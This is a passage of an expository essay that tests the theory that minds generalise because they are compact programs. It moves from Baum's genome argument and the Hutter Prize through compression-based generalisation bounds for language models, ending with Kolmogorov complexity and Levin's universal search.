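Baum places the compact program in the DNA rather than the brain. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into an often much longer executable that the machine runs. In Baum's theory, the genome is the source code and the brain contains the executable.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Baum puts its effective content at 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A human brain has on the order of 10^14 connections between nerve cells, over a million for each of those bits, so the genome can't list them one by one.

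Baum uses the growth of a limb to show how so little code can build so much. Human engineers would probably write separate specifications for the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels. These would be huge and could hardly evolve, because a mutation that improved a bone would be useless without matching mutations in the other three systems. The genome instead specifies the growth of the bones concisely and leaves the rest to search. Muscle cells attach to whatever bones are there and grow with use, nerves grow until they reach muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. If a mutation makes a bone longer, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels therefore adjust to it.

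This is also why random mutations so often produce something that works. A single change in a fly's genome can replace its balancing organs with a second pair of wings, or its antennae with legs. Baum argues that the genome codes for the mind in the same way, by providing enough initial structure for a series of searches to build the modules.

The limb is good evidence that a short genome can produce a complicated body. But a limb also depends on things outside the genome, such as exercise, which affects the size of its muscles. Experience shapes a brain in a similar way, and a lifetime of it could easily contribute more bits than the genome does. The example therefore doesn't establish how much of an adult mind was already in the DNA.

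Others have drawn more hopeful conclusions from the size of the genome. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) repeats an estimate that the difference between human and chimpanzee "software" might be as little as 11 kilobytes, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. Franz concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software. Baum would agree that the program is small, but he thinks it is hard to find.

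### How many trials evolution had

Baum estimates, very roughly, that evolution produced 10^35 creatures in the course of arriving at human beings. He compares this number with the work required by two ways of searching for a program.

One method is to try every program in order of length. With 10^35 trials, this search covers all programs of up to 115 bits. In the 2009 abstract, Baum gives the number of creatures as 10^44, citing someone else's estimate. That many trials, a billion times more, would extend the search by only 30 bits. For a program of 80 million bits, the number of candidates has about 24 million digits.

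The other search is a hypothetical algorithm that finds the best program of n bits after looking at only n^4 candidates. For n = 80 million, that is 4.1 × 10^31 candidates, which Baum rounds to 10^32. Evolution may have had that many trials, so he concludes that such a search had a chance of working.

This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the search had to try n^5 candidates, that would be 3.3 × 10^39, far more than the 10^35 in the book but well within the 10^44 in the abstract. If the program had the full 6 billion bits of the genome, even n^4 would be 1.3 × 10^39. And nobody has an algorithm that finds the best program by trying only n^4 or n^5 candidates. The calculation does show that evolution can't have searched exhaustively and must have used some structure in the problem.

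Baum has several suggestions for what that structure was. Evolution works by hill climbing, making small changes to something that already works and keeping those that help. Selection tests each change together with everything else in the organism. Later, evolution could also recombine large working parts. The gene *ey*, for example, amounts to an instruction to build an eye at a given place, so a mutation that moves the instruction can produce a whole eye somewhere else. Baum expects mechanisms like this to accumulate, because lineages that adapt quickly survive more upheavals.

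Baum writes in the 2009 abstract that evolution itself understands, because it can rapidly produce programs for new problems. The cognitive scientist Aarre Laakso (2004), who reviewed the book for *Metapsychology*, had assumed that phrases such as "evolution has learned to learn" were metaphorical. They are literally true under Baum's definition of understanding, which may be a reason to doubt the definition.

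Palermo finds the comparison between evolution and program search intriguing, but he points out that evolution has no fixed data set to reproduce and no single best organism to find. There are about 10^16 ants, so it's unclear that humans are the fitter species. A related problem is that the Occam bound, which provides the generalisation guarantee, applies to a rule that fits all the examples. Nearly all of the 10^35 creatures had a different genome from ours, so their lives didn't test our genome. Baum's argument is therefore an analogy with the theorem, and one can't infer a low error rate by comparing 80 million bits with 10^35 lives.

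### Evolving programs on a computer

Baum also tried to evolve intelligent programs, and Hoare's review describes the experiments. Each program had to build a column of coloured blocks that matched a given sequence. It could move only one block at a time, from the top of one of three columns to the top of another. Any programmer could write an efficient solution, but the evolving programs had to learn what the problem was as well as how to solve it.

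The first experiment imitated genetics. A computer generated random programs, ran each on 20 easy examples, deleted the worst, and combined parts of the best, occasionally adding mutations. After millions of generations, nothing like an intelligent program had emerged, and selection had even removed the early signs of intelligence.

The second imitated an economy. Each of 1,000 small programs, called agents, had a balance of simulated money. One agent at a time owned the right to make the next move and could auction it. The buyer made its move, then auctioned the right again, making a profit if it sold for more than it had paid. The agent that finished the column received a large payment, and agents that ran out of money were removed. After a few hundred thousand training examples, the agents together could solve problems with hundreds of blocks. They had divided into three types, each with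 its own useful move.

Baum attributes the success to the way money assigns credit. Agents that contribute nothing go bankrupt, so the population stays concise. But he had also given the agents a function that told them how many blocks were already in the right place. When he ran the same system on Rubik's cube without such a function, the results were unimpressive. The blocks experiment therefore shows that selection can assemble modules into a working program when someone supplies a good measure of progress. The Rubik's cube result gives some reason to doubt that selection can also find such a measure.

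### Who compresses what

Several theorists, including Baum, connect intelligence with compression, but they disagree about what is compressed and what does the compressing. Baum argues that evolution compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, and that an individual mostly runs the resulting program.

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, the agent that chooses its actions with Solomonoff's weights, around 2000. It starts with no evolved knowledge at all and compresses its own experience as it goes along. Each program q that fits everything it has done and observed so far is a world it might be living in, and it compares its possible strategies π by

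value of π = Σ_q 2^(−|q|) × (total reward π would earn in world q),

and takes the first action of the best strategy.

Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is an ideal that nobody can run. Franz describes an approximation from 2011 that learned to play Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without separate programming for each. This was possible because it considered only worlds where the next observation depends on a limited number of recent ones. Franz doubts that the approach extends much further.

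Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, uses compression to explain curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes that an agent should store its history and get a reward whenever it learns to store the same history in fewer bits. If a new insight shrinks the record from 10,000 bits to 7,000, the reward is 3,000. The agent gets no reward for watching a dark room, because the record is already as short as it can be, or television static, because no learning will shorten the record. The agent therefore looks for data that it can't yet compress but can soon learn to. AIXI needs no separate curiosity, since it explores only as far as exploring leads to reward. In Baum's theory, evolution has to supply any such drive, along with hunger and pain.

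Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of program length, holds that scientists compress observations. In his view, a scientific theory is a program that computes the observations, and it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. Bowery (2023) quotes a slogan that sums up this view, "Compression is comprehension", in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!* Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that for any set of ink spots on a page, there is a formula whose curve passes through them all. We learn nothing from the formula if it is as complicated as a list of the spots.

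Premise 5 depends on something close to this definition rather than Baum's. Someone could understand a domain in Baum's sense without being able to state a short theory of it, as native speakers understand the grammar of their language.

### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter funded a contest that uses compression to measure intelligence. Entrants must now compress the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia snapshot so that anyone can recover every character.

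A program that predicts text well can compress it well, because it can use short codes for likely continuations. A word with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and a word with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Matt Mahoney, who wrote the first baseline program for the Hutter Prize, gave an example in the discussion below Bowery (2006), *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*. A good compressor should assign a higher probability to "the boat went through the lock" than to "the boat went through the padlock", which requires some knowledge of boats and locks.

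The Hutter Prize rules add the size of the software to the size of the compressed file, so entrants gain nothing by hiding Wikipedia inside the program. The software may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and must finish in about 50 hours on the test machine. An entry that beats the record by x% earns x% of €500,000, with a minimum of 1%.

As of April 2026, the contest's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed the record as 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth the size of the original file. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and won €7,950. The baseline from July 2019 was 116,673,681 bytes, so five years of work had reduced the size by 5%.

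It isn't clear that this progress is progress in intelligence. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk from January 2026, Fraser asks whether the winning programs learn syntax and meaning or just formatting, and suspects that recent entries may be overfitted to the file. The rules permit overfitting, since a program is allowed to fail on any other text. The *fx2-cmix* code page lists improvements that include a new order for the articles and a conversion step made for Wikipedia. The people who thought of these changes were clever, but the changes won't carry over to another text.

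Ben Rudiak-Gould raised a deeper objection on the day of the launch. A perfect record of every physics experiment might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of noise, so a compressor that had discovered the theory would save almost nothing. He argued that intelligence is more about finding what is important. Mahoney answered that Wikipedia contains little noise, and that any noise adds equally to every entrant's file size. That keeps the ranking fair, but a large advance in understanding could still reduce the file size only slightly.

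The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* criticizes the rule that counts a program's size toward its score. If a model is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size. The contest uses only one gigabyte, which excludes modern language models almost by definition. The essay proposes testing programs on future Wikipedia edits instead, because nobody can include those in a program beforehand.

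This criticism also matters for premise 2, because an Occam program only has to be short relative to its data. A one-terabyte model is a thousand times longer than one gigabyte of Wikipedia, but it might be short relative to everything it was trained to predict.

### What the reviewers disputed

Baum claims in the book that a small representation captures real meaning if enough data is compressed into it. Laakso's main objection is that WinZip compresses files and nobody thinks it understands them. He asks why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things, and compressed them better, would understand anything, and he finds no answer in the book. His objection applies almost unchanged to the Hutter Prize, which began two years after he wrote.

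WinZip mostly looks for strings that have occurred before, which limits how much it can compress. To do much better, a compressor has to predict text it has never seen, and Mahoney's padlock example shows why that takes knowledge. Besides prediction, Baum's definition requires a program to exploit the structure it captures, so a compressor that only shrinks files would not meet it, however well it predicted.

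Hoare, then at Microsoft Research, rejected the idea that the mind is a program. Baum had claimed an "overwhelming consensus" for it, and Hoare replied that many computer scientists have severe doubts. He said the brain differs from a computer because it has billions of components working at once, is largely analogue, and probably involves chance. He added that a program can simulate the motions of the planets, but this doesn't make the solar system a computer.

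Most of these differences do little to weaken premise 2. Programs can run on many processors and use random numbers, and according to the theory, a short *description* generalises whatever physical system it describes. Hoare's suggestion that the brain may match patterns in a massive table of stored memories is a more serious objection. A table that grows with every new case is not a compact program, so if minds worked mainly in that way, premise 2 would be false.

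Laakso also doubts the weight that Baum gives to DNA. Baum says linguists agree that humans evolved specifically to learn language. Laakso emphatically denies that there is such a consensus, and cites Michael Tomasello's work on how children construct a language from use. He also complains that the book never explains what it means for learning to be "biased in" to an animal, and finds it implausible that every new mathematical axiom was already inherent in the genome. In a favourable review, *Is That All There Is?*, Voron calls the idea that DNA encodes our understanding of the world "a far stretch", but thinks Baum makes it convincing.

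### What language models change

In 2009, Baum wrote that purely automatic methods of building a program that understands were "hopeless". He argued that nobody could match the number of trials that evolution had, and that a system that could easily add new knowledge without a strong constraint "can (and will) simply memorize" its examples.

Language models are a direct test of this. Their designers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but the numbers in the network start out random, and an automatic process adjusts them to predict text. No designer writes modules for space, causes or grammar, and the networks have no evolved genome. They still acquire broad competence, including the use of language, which Baum had thought depended on modules from the genes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made mistakes such as warning that cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice is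 deadly, and a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory article still named a genome as the important thing it lacked. Later models became far more capable without being given a genome.

This refutes the claim that automatic methods were hopeless and seriously weakens the claim that broad competence requires innate modules. It also favours the rival view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the mind is mostly the product of a general learning mechanism. The two views differ over how much specific knowledge comes from the genome rather than from a lifetime of learning.

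Even if a machine can learn something without a genome, humans may still rely on innate structure to learn it. Mahoney estimated that a young child hears the equivalent of 100 megabytes of text, and that an educated adult's knowledge corresponds to about a gigabyte. Language models train on thousands of times more. Innate structure is an obvious candidate for what makes up the difference. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues for it because, he says, animals rely mainly on innate structure while AI relies mainly on learning. He uses the term "genomic bottleneck" to describe how the brain's wiring diagram has to pass through a much smaller genome. The bottleneck certainly exists, but a small genome could equally well encode a simple learning rule that leaves the details to experience.

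Another reason language models don't completely refute Baum is that they learn from text. Baum attributes most of the difference between humans and apes to programming that people accumulated over thousands of years and passed on through language, and text records that programming. If words are labels for modules, a model trained on text benefits from a division into concepts that evolution and culture had already worked out. Hsu expected something similar in 2009, when he wrote that the best hope for AI was to exploit the programs that evolution had found.

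Baum's central claim, that a mind generalises because its program is compact, has not yet been refuted. He was wrong that automatic training would only produce memorisation, but he could still be right that anything that doesn't memorise must be compact. Settling this requires measuring the networks themselves.

### Short or fast

An animal's program has to finish in time as well as being short, and time-bounded complexity allows for this by setting a fixed limit on the number of steps. A measure due to Leonid Levin, which Franz uses to define progress in compression, puts a price on running time instead:

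Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x in t steps.

In Levin's measure, each doubling of the running time adds as much to a program's score as one extra bit of length, so slow programs are penalized only lightly. A program of 1,000 bits that needs 2^60 steps scores 1,060, and one of 1,100 bits that needs 2^10 steps scores 1,110. The first ranks better because its score is lower, but on a computer that does a billion steps a second it takes over 36 years, while the second takes about a microsecond. For an agent with a deadline, the fixed limit on running time is better, because it rules out the slow program altogether.

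The extra 100 bits also have little effect on generalisation. At the 5% error used earlier, the Occam bound requires about 1,400 more examples because of them. So a fast program can be much longer than the shortest one and still predict well, if there is enough data.

Hsu compares Baum's programs to the theories that physicists use at one level of description, such as molecules or bulk solids. He suggests that the extra length goes to storing such theories, which an agent must do if it has to act quickly, because it can't derive the behaviour of a thrown stone from its atoms while the stone is in the air.

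Baum distinguishes between source code, which corresponds to the genome, and the executable, which corresponds to the brain. The genome can be short and slow because it has years to build a brain, while the brain has to be fast and can be enormous. Only the genome is compact in Baum's sense. The brain, which does the thinking, is a very long program that grew from a short one. A description of an adult brain in terms of its genome, growth conditions and experiences might be far shorter than a list of its connections. But to predict the brain's behavior from that description, one would first have to simulate the years of growth.

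## Whether trained neural networks are short programs

Measured by file size, a large language model is a very long program. One version of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has 7 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 14 gigabytes, 1,400 times the 10 megabytes that Baum allows for the program in human DNA. The largest version is ten times as large.

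A network of that size can also memorise its training examples, even when their labels are random, so the class of rules it can represent is far too rich for the VC bound to guarantee anything. Yet trained networks do well on new cases. If premise 1 is the reason, a trained network must have a much shorter description than the list of its weights.

Such descriptions can exist. A network with a billion weights all equal to zero makes a huge file, but "a billion zeros" describes it completely. In a talk, *How do we build a general intelligence?* (2024), Andrew Gordon Wilson similarly warns against confusing flexibility with complexity. Flexibility is the range of functions a network could compute, which the number of weights roughly indicates. He also reports that untrained GPT models with random weights already favour simple sequences over complex ones. The architecture would then work like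 a code fixed before the data came in, as the Occam bound requires. The length of a trained network in such a code still has to be measured.

### The loss is a length in bits

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

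Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns those probabilities into a compressed file. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit "the cat sat". The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender then divides the share belonging to "the" among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for each remaining token.

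| Token | Probability from the model | Interval afterwards | −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| cat | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 2 |
| sat | 0.8 | 0.125 to 0.225 | 0.32 |

The last interval is 0.1 wide, the product of the three probabilities, and −log₂ 0.1 is 3.32, the sum of the last column. The sender then finds the shortest binary string that keeps the number inside the interval whatever digits follow. Here it is 0010, because every binary fraction that starts with those digits lies between 0.125 and 0.1875. The receiver runs the same model, finds that the number falls in the share for "the", divides that share in the same way, and recovers "cat" and then "sat".

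So the message takes four bits and the total loss is 3.32 bits. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is, so for a book the loss and the compressed file size are practically the same. If the model had given "sat" a probability of 0.05, the total would have been four bits higher.

Training a model to predict the next token is therefore training it to compress, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) points out. A file compressor such as gzip can also be used to predict. You append each possible next byte in turn and give more probability to the ones that lengthen the compressed file least. When the paper used gzip this way to fill in the right half of photographs, the results were much noisier than a language model's. One reason is that gzip saves space by matching whole strings that appeared earlier, and testing one byte at a time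 can miss those savings.

Compressors built from language models are competitive, but predictors built from compressors lag far behind the best language models. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) addresses this asymmetry and proves that good next-token models are equivalent to good compression schemes of a particular type, which it calls monotone. The slogan that prediction is compression should therefore be used with some care about which compressors it covers.

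### Charging for the weights

A receiver can't decode the four-bit message without the model, so the total length has to include the model. Both the Hutter Prize and the two-part code of minimum description length include it.

Delétang and his colleagues calculated compressed sizes for one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text (the Hutter Prize file), greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They did this with and without including the size of the model, counting each weight as two bytes. The figures give compressed size as a percentage of original size. Those for gzip and LZMA2, the method 7-Zip uses, come from compressing each file whole.

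| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained almost entirely on text, compressed images better than the image format PNG and speech better than the audio format FLAC. PNG reduced the images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%. (The paper's abstract reports 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla, which are better than the figures in its own table.) Some of what the model learned from text therefore carries over to images and sound.

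Counting the model reverses the ranking, because it means sending 140 gigabytes of weights to save most of one gigabyte. Chinchilla saves 24 percentage points more than gzip on Wikipedia, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its own size. That is less than the terabytes of text that models of this kind learn from.

The small network is a short program, with weights that take up 6.4 megabytes. The weights and the compressed text together are still much smaller than LZMA2's output, although the Hutter Prize record of about 11% is far better. The network was trained on only the first tenth of the file. But it makes images and speech more than twice as long, so the structure it captured is that of Wikipedia pages. Delétang and his colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of data, bigger networks help until the extra weights take up more space than they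 save. With more data, networks can grow larger before this happens.

Counting two bytes per weight may greatly overstate the length of the shortest program that produces a network's weights. Delétang and his colleagues ran file compressors on the weights of a 38-million-parameter network and reduced them only to about 90% of their original size. But a much shorter program could still exist, since file compressors can't shorten the digits of pi either, even though a short program can generate them.

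### Sending the training instead

Prequential coding avoids the question of how to write the weights down by never sending them. The sender and the receiver start from the same training script and the same random seed, so they have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, which is expensive because that network predicts badly. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides train on it, which leaves them with identical, slightly better networks. They use these for the second batch, and continue to the end of the text. The total cost is

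size of the training script + the loss on each batch *before* training on it, summed over all batches.

Suppose a network with 7 billion weights averages 5 bits per token on the first 10 billion tokens of its training text and 3 bits on the next 990 billion. Encoding the whole text then takes 50 + 2,970 = 3,020 billion bits. If the receiver had the finished network from the start, it would take 3,000 billion, at 3 bits per token. Learning therefore adds 20 billion bits, while the weights take up 112 billion in a file, at 16 bits each. On this accounting, most of the file is not information about the text.

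Delétang and his colleagues note that prequential coding compresses better than the two-part code when networks have more weights than they need, a result they credit to Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier (2018). They didn't use prequential coding because the sender and receiver both have to train the network, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Researchers have mostly used it as a measurement tool. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) lists studies that used it to measure what a network had learned, or how useful its internal representations were for a new task.

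Prequential coding supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Each batch is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so a short total code already means that the network generalised, and can't also explain why it did. The receiver needs both the script and the text to rebuild the network, and the text is much longer than the weights. The 20 billion bits in the example wouldn't be enough on their own. A short recipe for a network doesn't make the network itself short, and the same is true of the adult brain in Baum's theory.

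### Guarantees for real language models

The Occam bound requires a description that someone can write down, and for a long time nobody had a short enough description of a language model. The bounds people calculated were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error as bad as random guessing.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful ones. They started from the version of the bound for rules that make some mistakes, which for a loss in bits becomes

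loss on new text ≤ loss on the training text + Δ √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

leaving out some small terms. Here |h| is the compressed size of the network in bits, m is the number of independent examples, and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss. For a language model Δ is infinite, because a token that the model considers impossible would cost infinitely many bits. They therefore mixed a little random guessing into every prediction. If a tenth of the probability goes to random guessing among 50,000 tokens, no token can cost more than about 19 bits.

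To make |h| small, they trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The networks had 124 million weights, but training adjusted only a much shorter list of numbers, which determined how far each weight moved from its random starting value. A random seed produces the starting values, so the seed and the short list are enough to specify the network.

With whole documents as the examples, the theorem guaranteed that the restricted network's loss would be at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its actual loss on new text was 10.53, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. An unrestricted network of the same size had an actual loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is useless because random guessing does better.

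A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) by counting tokens instead of documents. This makes m much larger, so the network can be much longer and still satisfy the bound. The usual proof fails because tokens in a text depend on one another, so they used a different inequality that allows for this dependence. They rounded each weight of public Llama 2 models to about 2 bits and calculated the bound on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens.

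| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guaranteed error on the single most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

At 2 bits per weight, the smallest model has about 14 billion bits. Writing out 1.2 trillion tokens without a model, at 15 bits each, takes about 18 trillion bits, so the model is about 1,300 times shorter than the data it accounts for. The largest model is about 130 times shorter. These networks write good text, and by the standard of premise 1 they are Occam programs.

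However, the guarantee only concerns how well the model would predict, on average, if the next token were drawn again in each context that occurred in the data. A sentence that begins "She opened the" could continue in many ways, so remembering what came next isn't enough to predict well. The guarantee doesn't cover new contexts, where people most want a model to generalise. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average is still informative, because an estimate of it closely tracked the accuracy of GPT-2 models of different sizes on separate tasks.

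### Are bigger networks simpler?

In the 2023 experiments, larger networks seemed more compressible. Guaranteed losses for networks with 354 to 849 million weights ranged from 11.95 to 12.10 bits, all slightly better than the smallest network's 12.12. But the differences are tiny, and the error rates for the most likely token don't follow the same pattern. In the 2024 results, the bound clearly gets worse with size. If Δ is about 18 bits, model length adds about 1.1 bits to the bound for the 7-billion-weight model and about 3.6 for the 70-billion-weight model, which is more than the larger model's better predictions can offset.

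That comparison holds the data fixed while the network grows, but in practice developers increase both together. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case, assuming the ratio of weights to tokens that makes the best use of computing power. That ratio stays constant as models grow, while rounding the weights does less damage in larger models, so the gap between training loss and the loss on new text should shrink. The paper also argues that the information a network takes in grows more slowly than its capacity. If that is right, file size overstates how much a model has learned by more as models get larger.

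### Rules or a table?

Hoare suggested that a brain might simply match patterns in a massive table of memories. That idea can be tested directly for language models. A Markov chain is a table of which tokens followed each short run of tokens, and how often. Lotfi and colleagues calculated their bound for Markov chains and for small GPT-2 networks limited to the same small number of preceding tokens.

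The table did better with zero or one preceding tokens. With two, its bound was 15.3 bits against 9.0 for the network, and with four it was 22.4 against 7.9, because the number of table entries grows rapidly as tokens are added. A network that could see 1,024 tokens reached 7.6 bits, and no table got below 10.5. So the network is more compact than a table of this kind, although someone could design a cleverer table.

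Networks also memorise. In another experiment, Lotfi and her colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short arithmetic formulas and others drawn at random from the same numbers. When they then rounded the weights more and more coarsely, the networks forgot the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones. Real text contains both regularities and arbitrary facts, such as telephone numbers, so a language model probably contains both compact rules that survive coarse rounding and a large store of details that doesn't. Only the rules fit Baum's picture, and we can't tell from the file size how much of the network they take up.

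### Compression and ability go together

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, asked whether models that compress better are also more capable. They tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression as the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers that it was unlikely to have trained on.

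The correlation between the average benchmark score and bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points. The correlation held across models from different companies and with different architectures. The text has to suit the task, since compression of web pages predicted mathematical ability much less well than compression of mathematics papers did. Huang and colleagues left the three Qwen models, from Alibaba, out of the mathematics fit because they showed signs of having been trained on some of the benchmark questions.

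This is a strong regularity, but it doesn't bear on whether capable networks are short. Huang and his colleagues reasonably didn't count the size of the weights, which becomes negligible relative to the compressed text if one compresses enough of it. Their measure of compression is therefore just the loss, and they found that models that predict text better also answer questions better. Part of this agreement is built into the method. On one of the knowledge tests, for example, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, and those probabilities also determine the code length.

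The correlation also does not show that compression causes ability. More data and computing power improve both, and would produce the same straight line even if compression and ability had no effect on each other. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which extends the measure from single models to systems that act with tools, cites the correlation as a reason to treat compression as a useful measure of intelligence. Compression can be useful in this way even if it does not produce intelligence.

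Tuning models for conversation makes them more helpful to most users, but the conversational versions of Llama 2 had worse bounds on ordinary text than the originals. Huang and his colleagues excluded tuned models because these models no longer model arbitrary text.

### Making compression the goal

Better evidence for a causal link would be a system that was built to minimise description length and became capable as a result. The closest example is CompressARC, which Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

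CompressARC has 76,000 weights and sees no data except the puzzle in front of it. The idea is to find a short program that prints the entire puzzle, including the missing answer, which may be anything. If the program is short enough to have found the rule, the answer it prints should follow the rule too. The program feeds an array of numbers, z, into a network that predicts the colour of every cell. Training then minimises

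bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct the network's errors in the known grids.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training set, with two guesses allowed and about 20 minutes of training on each puzzle. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, records a third-place paper award for the work and calls its generalisation remarkable. Other methods score higher with more data, and one of OpenAI's large models had already reached 87.5% in 2024, but 20% is impressive for a system with no earlier training.

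One of the puzzles asks the solver to colour boxes according to their position. When Liao and Gu examined z after training, 14 of its 18 parts had dropped to zero information. The other four held the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table linking colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would state the rule. In some repetitions, one of these four also dropped to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer.

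It is less clear that CompressARC succeeds by finding short programs. Liao and Gu engineered the network heavily for these puzzles. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike, and has built-in operations such as shifting by one cell. The image network lacked these features, so the gap between 0.75% and 20% may come from the architecture as much as from the training goal. The quantity that training minimises also leaves out the weights. At 16 bits each, they take 1.2 million bits, while eight grids of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours take fewer than 2,700. The complete program is therefore far longer than the puzzle, unless the weights have a much shorter description. CompressARC supports a narrower claim, that penalising information can push a network with the right built-in assumptions towards the right rule.

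### Asking a model to write the program

A language model compresses text implicitly, through its predictions. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to compress explicitly, by writing the shortest program that prints a given sequence of bytes. One example sequence has 74 bytes, or 592 bits, and consists mostly of runs of numbers that increase in regular steps. Arithmetic coding with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits, partly because the start of each new run is hard to predict. A program that specifies the runs takes 320 bits.

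The models did badly on real data. For 128-byte sequences of Wikipedia text, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program with the correct output 54% of the time, and these correct programs were on average almost twice as long as the gzip-compressed text. Yoran and his colleagues inspected samples of the correct programs from GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model, and over 95% of those for real data just contained the sequence in some form. These models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

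The models' poor compression is partly due to the task itself. A program that outputs 128 bytes of English has to contain any knowledge of English it uses, while a language model stores that knowledge in its weights, whose size most comparisons don't count. Many such passages may have no program much shorter than themselves.

Yoran and colleagues also trained models on a million pairs of programs and outputs, using a simple language for building number sequences. The best model wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new sequences from the same source, and those programs were on average 44% shorter than gzip's output. On real audio, text and DNA, it succeeded at most one time in a thousand. The training pairs were easy to make by writing random programs and running them, but making pairs from real data would require finding a program that produces each given output.

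## Why short programs are hard to find

Running a program to get its output is easy, but finding a short program that produces a given output requires a search. Several kinds of theorems limit how well any such search can do. The strictest limit applies to the Kolmogorov complexity K itself.

### No program computes K

The proof is a version of the Berry paradox, which Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, a junior librarian at Oxford. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has 57 letters, so the number it describes would be definable in under sixty letters, which is a contradiction.

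Suppose a 100,000-bit program computes K(x) for every string x. We could add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is at least a million. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. The loop takes perhaps a thousand bits, so the whole program is about 101,000 bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer than a million bits, we could use a larger number N in the loop, since writing N takes only about log₂ N bits. So no program computes K.

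A loop that searches for a *proof* that some string has a K above a million leads to the same contradiction, which is why provable complexity has an upper limit.

We can still approach K from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and noting whenever a shorter one prints x. We can never be certain that the latest program we find is the shortest, but this matters little for premise 3, since an Occam program need not be the shortest.

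### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that copes with programs that never stop. It works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits from the beginning, and gives a program of ℓ bits 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves the allowance. If no program is the beginning of another, the allowances in round k add up to at most 2^k steps. A program of ℓ bits that prints x in t steps will succeed once k reaches ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. Ignoring the cost of switching between programs, the whole search therefore takes at most

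4 × 2^ℓ × t steps.

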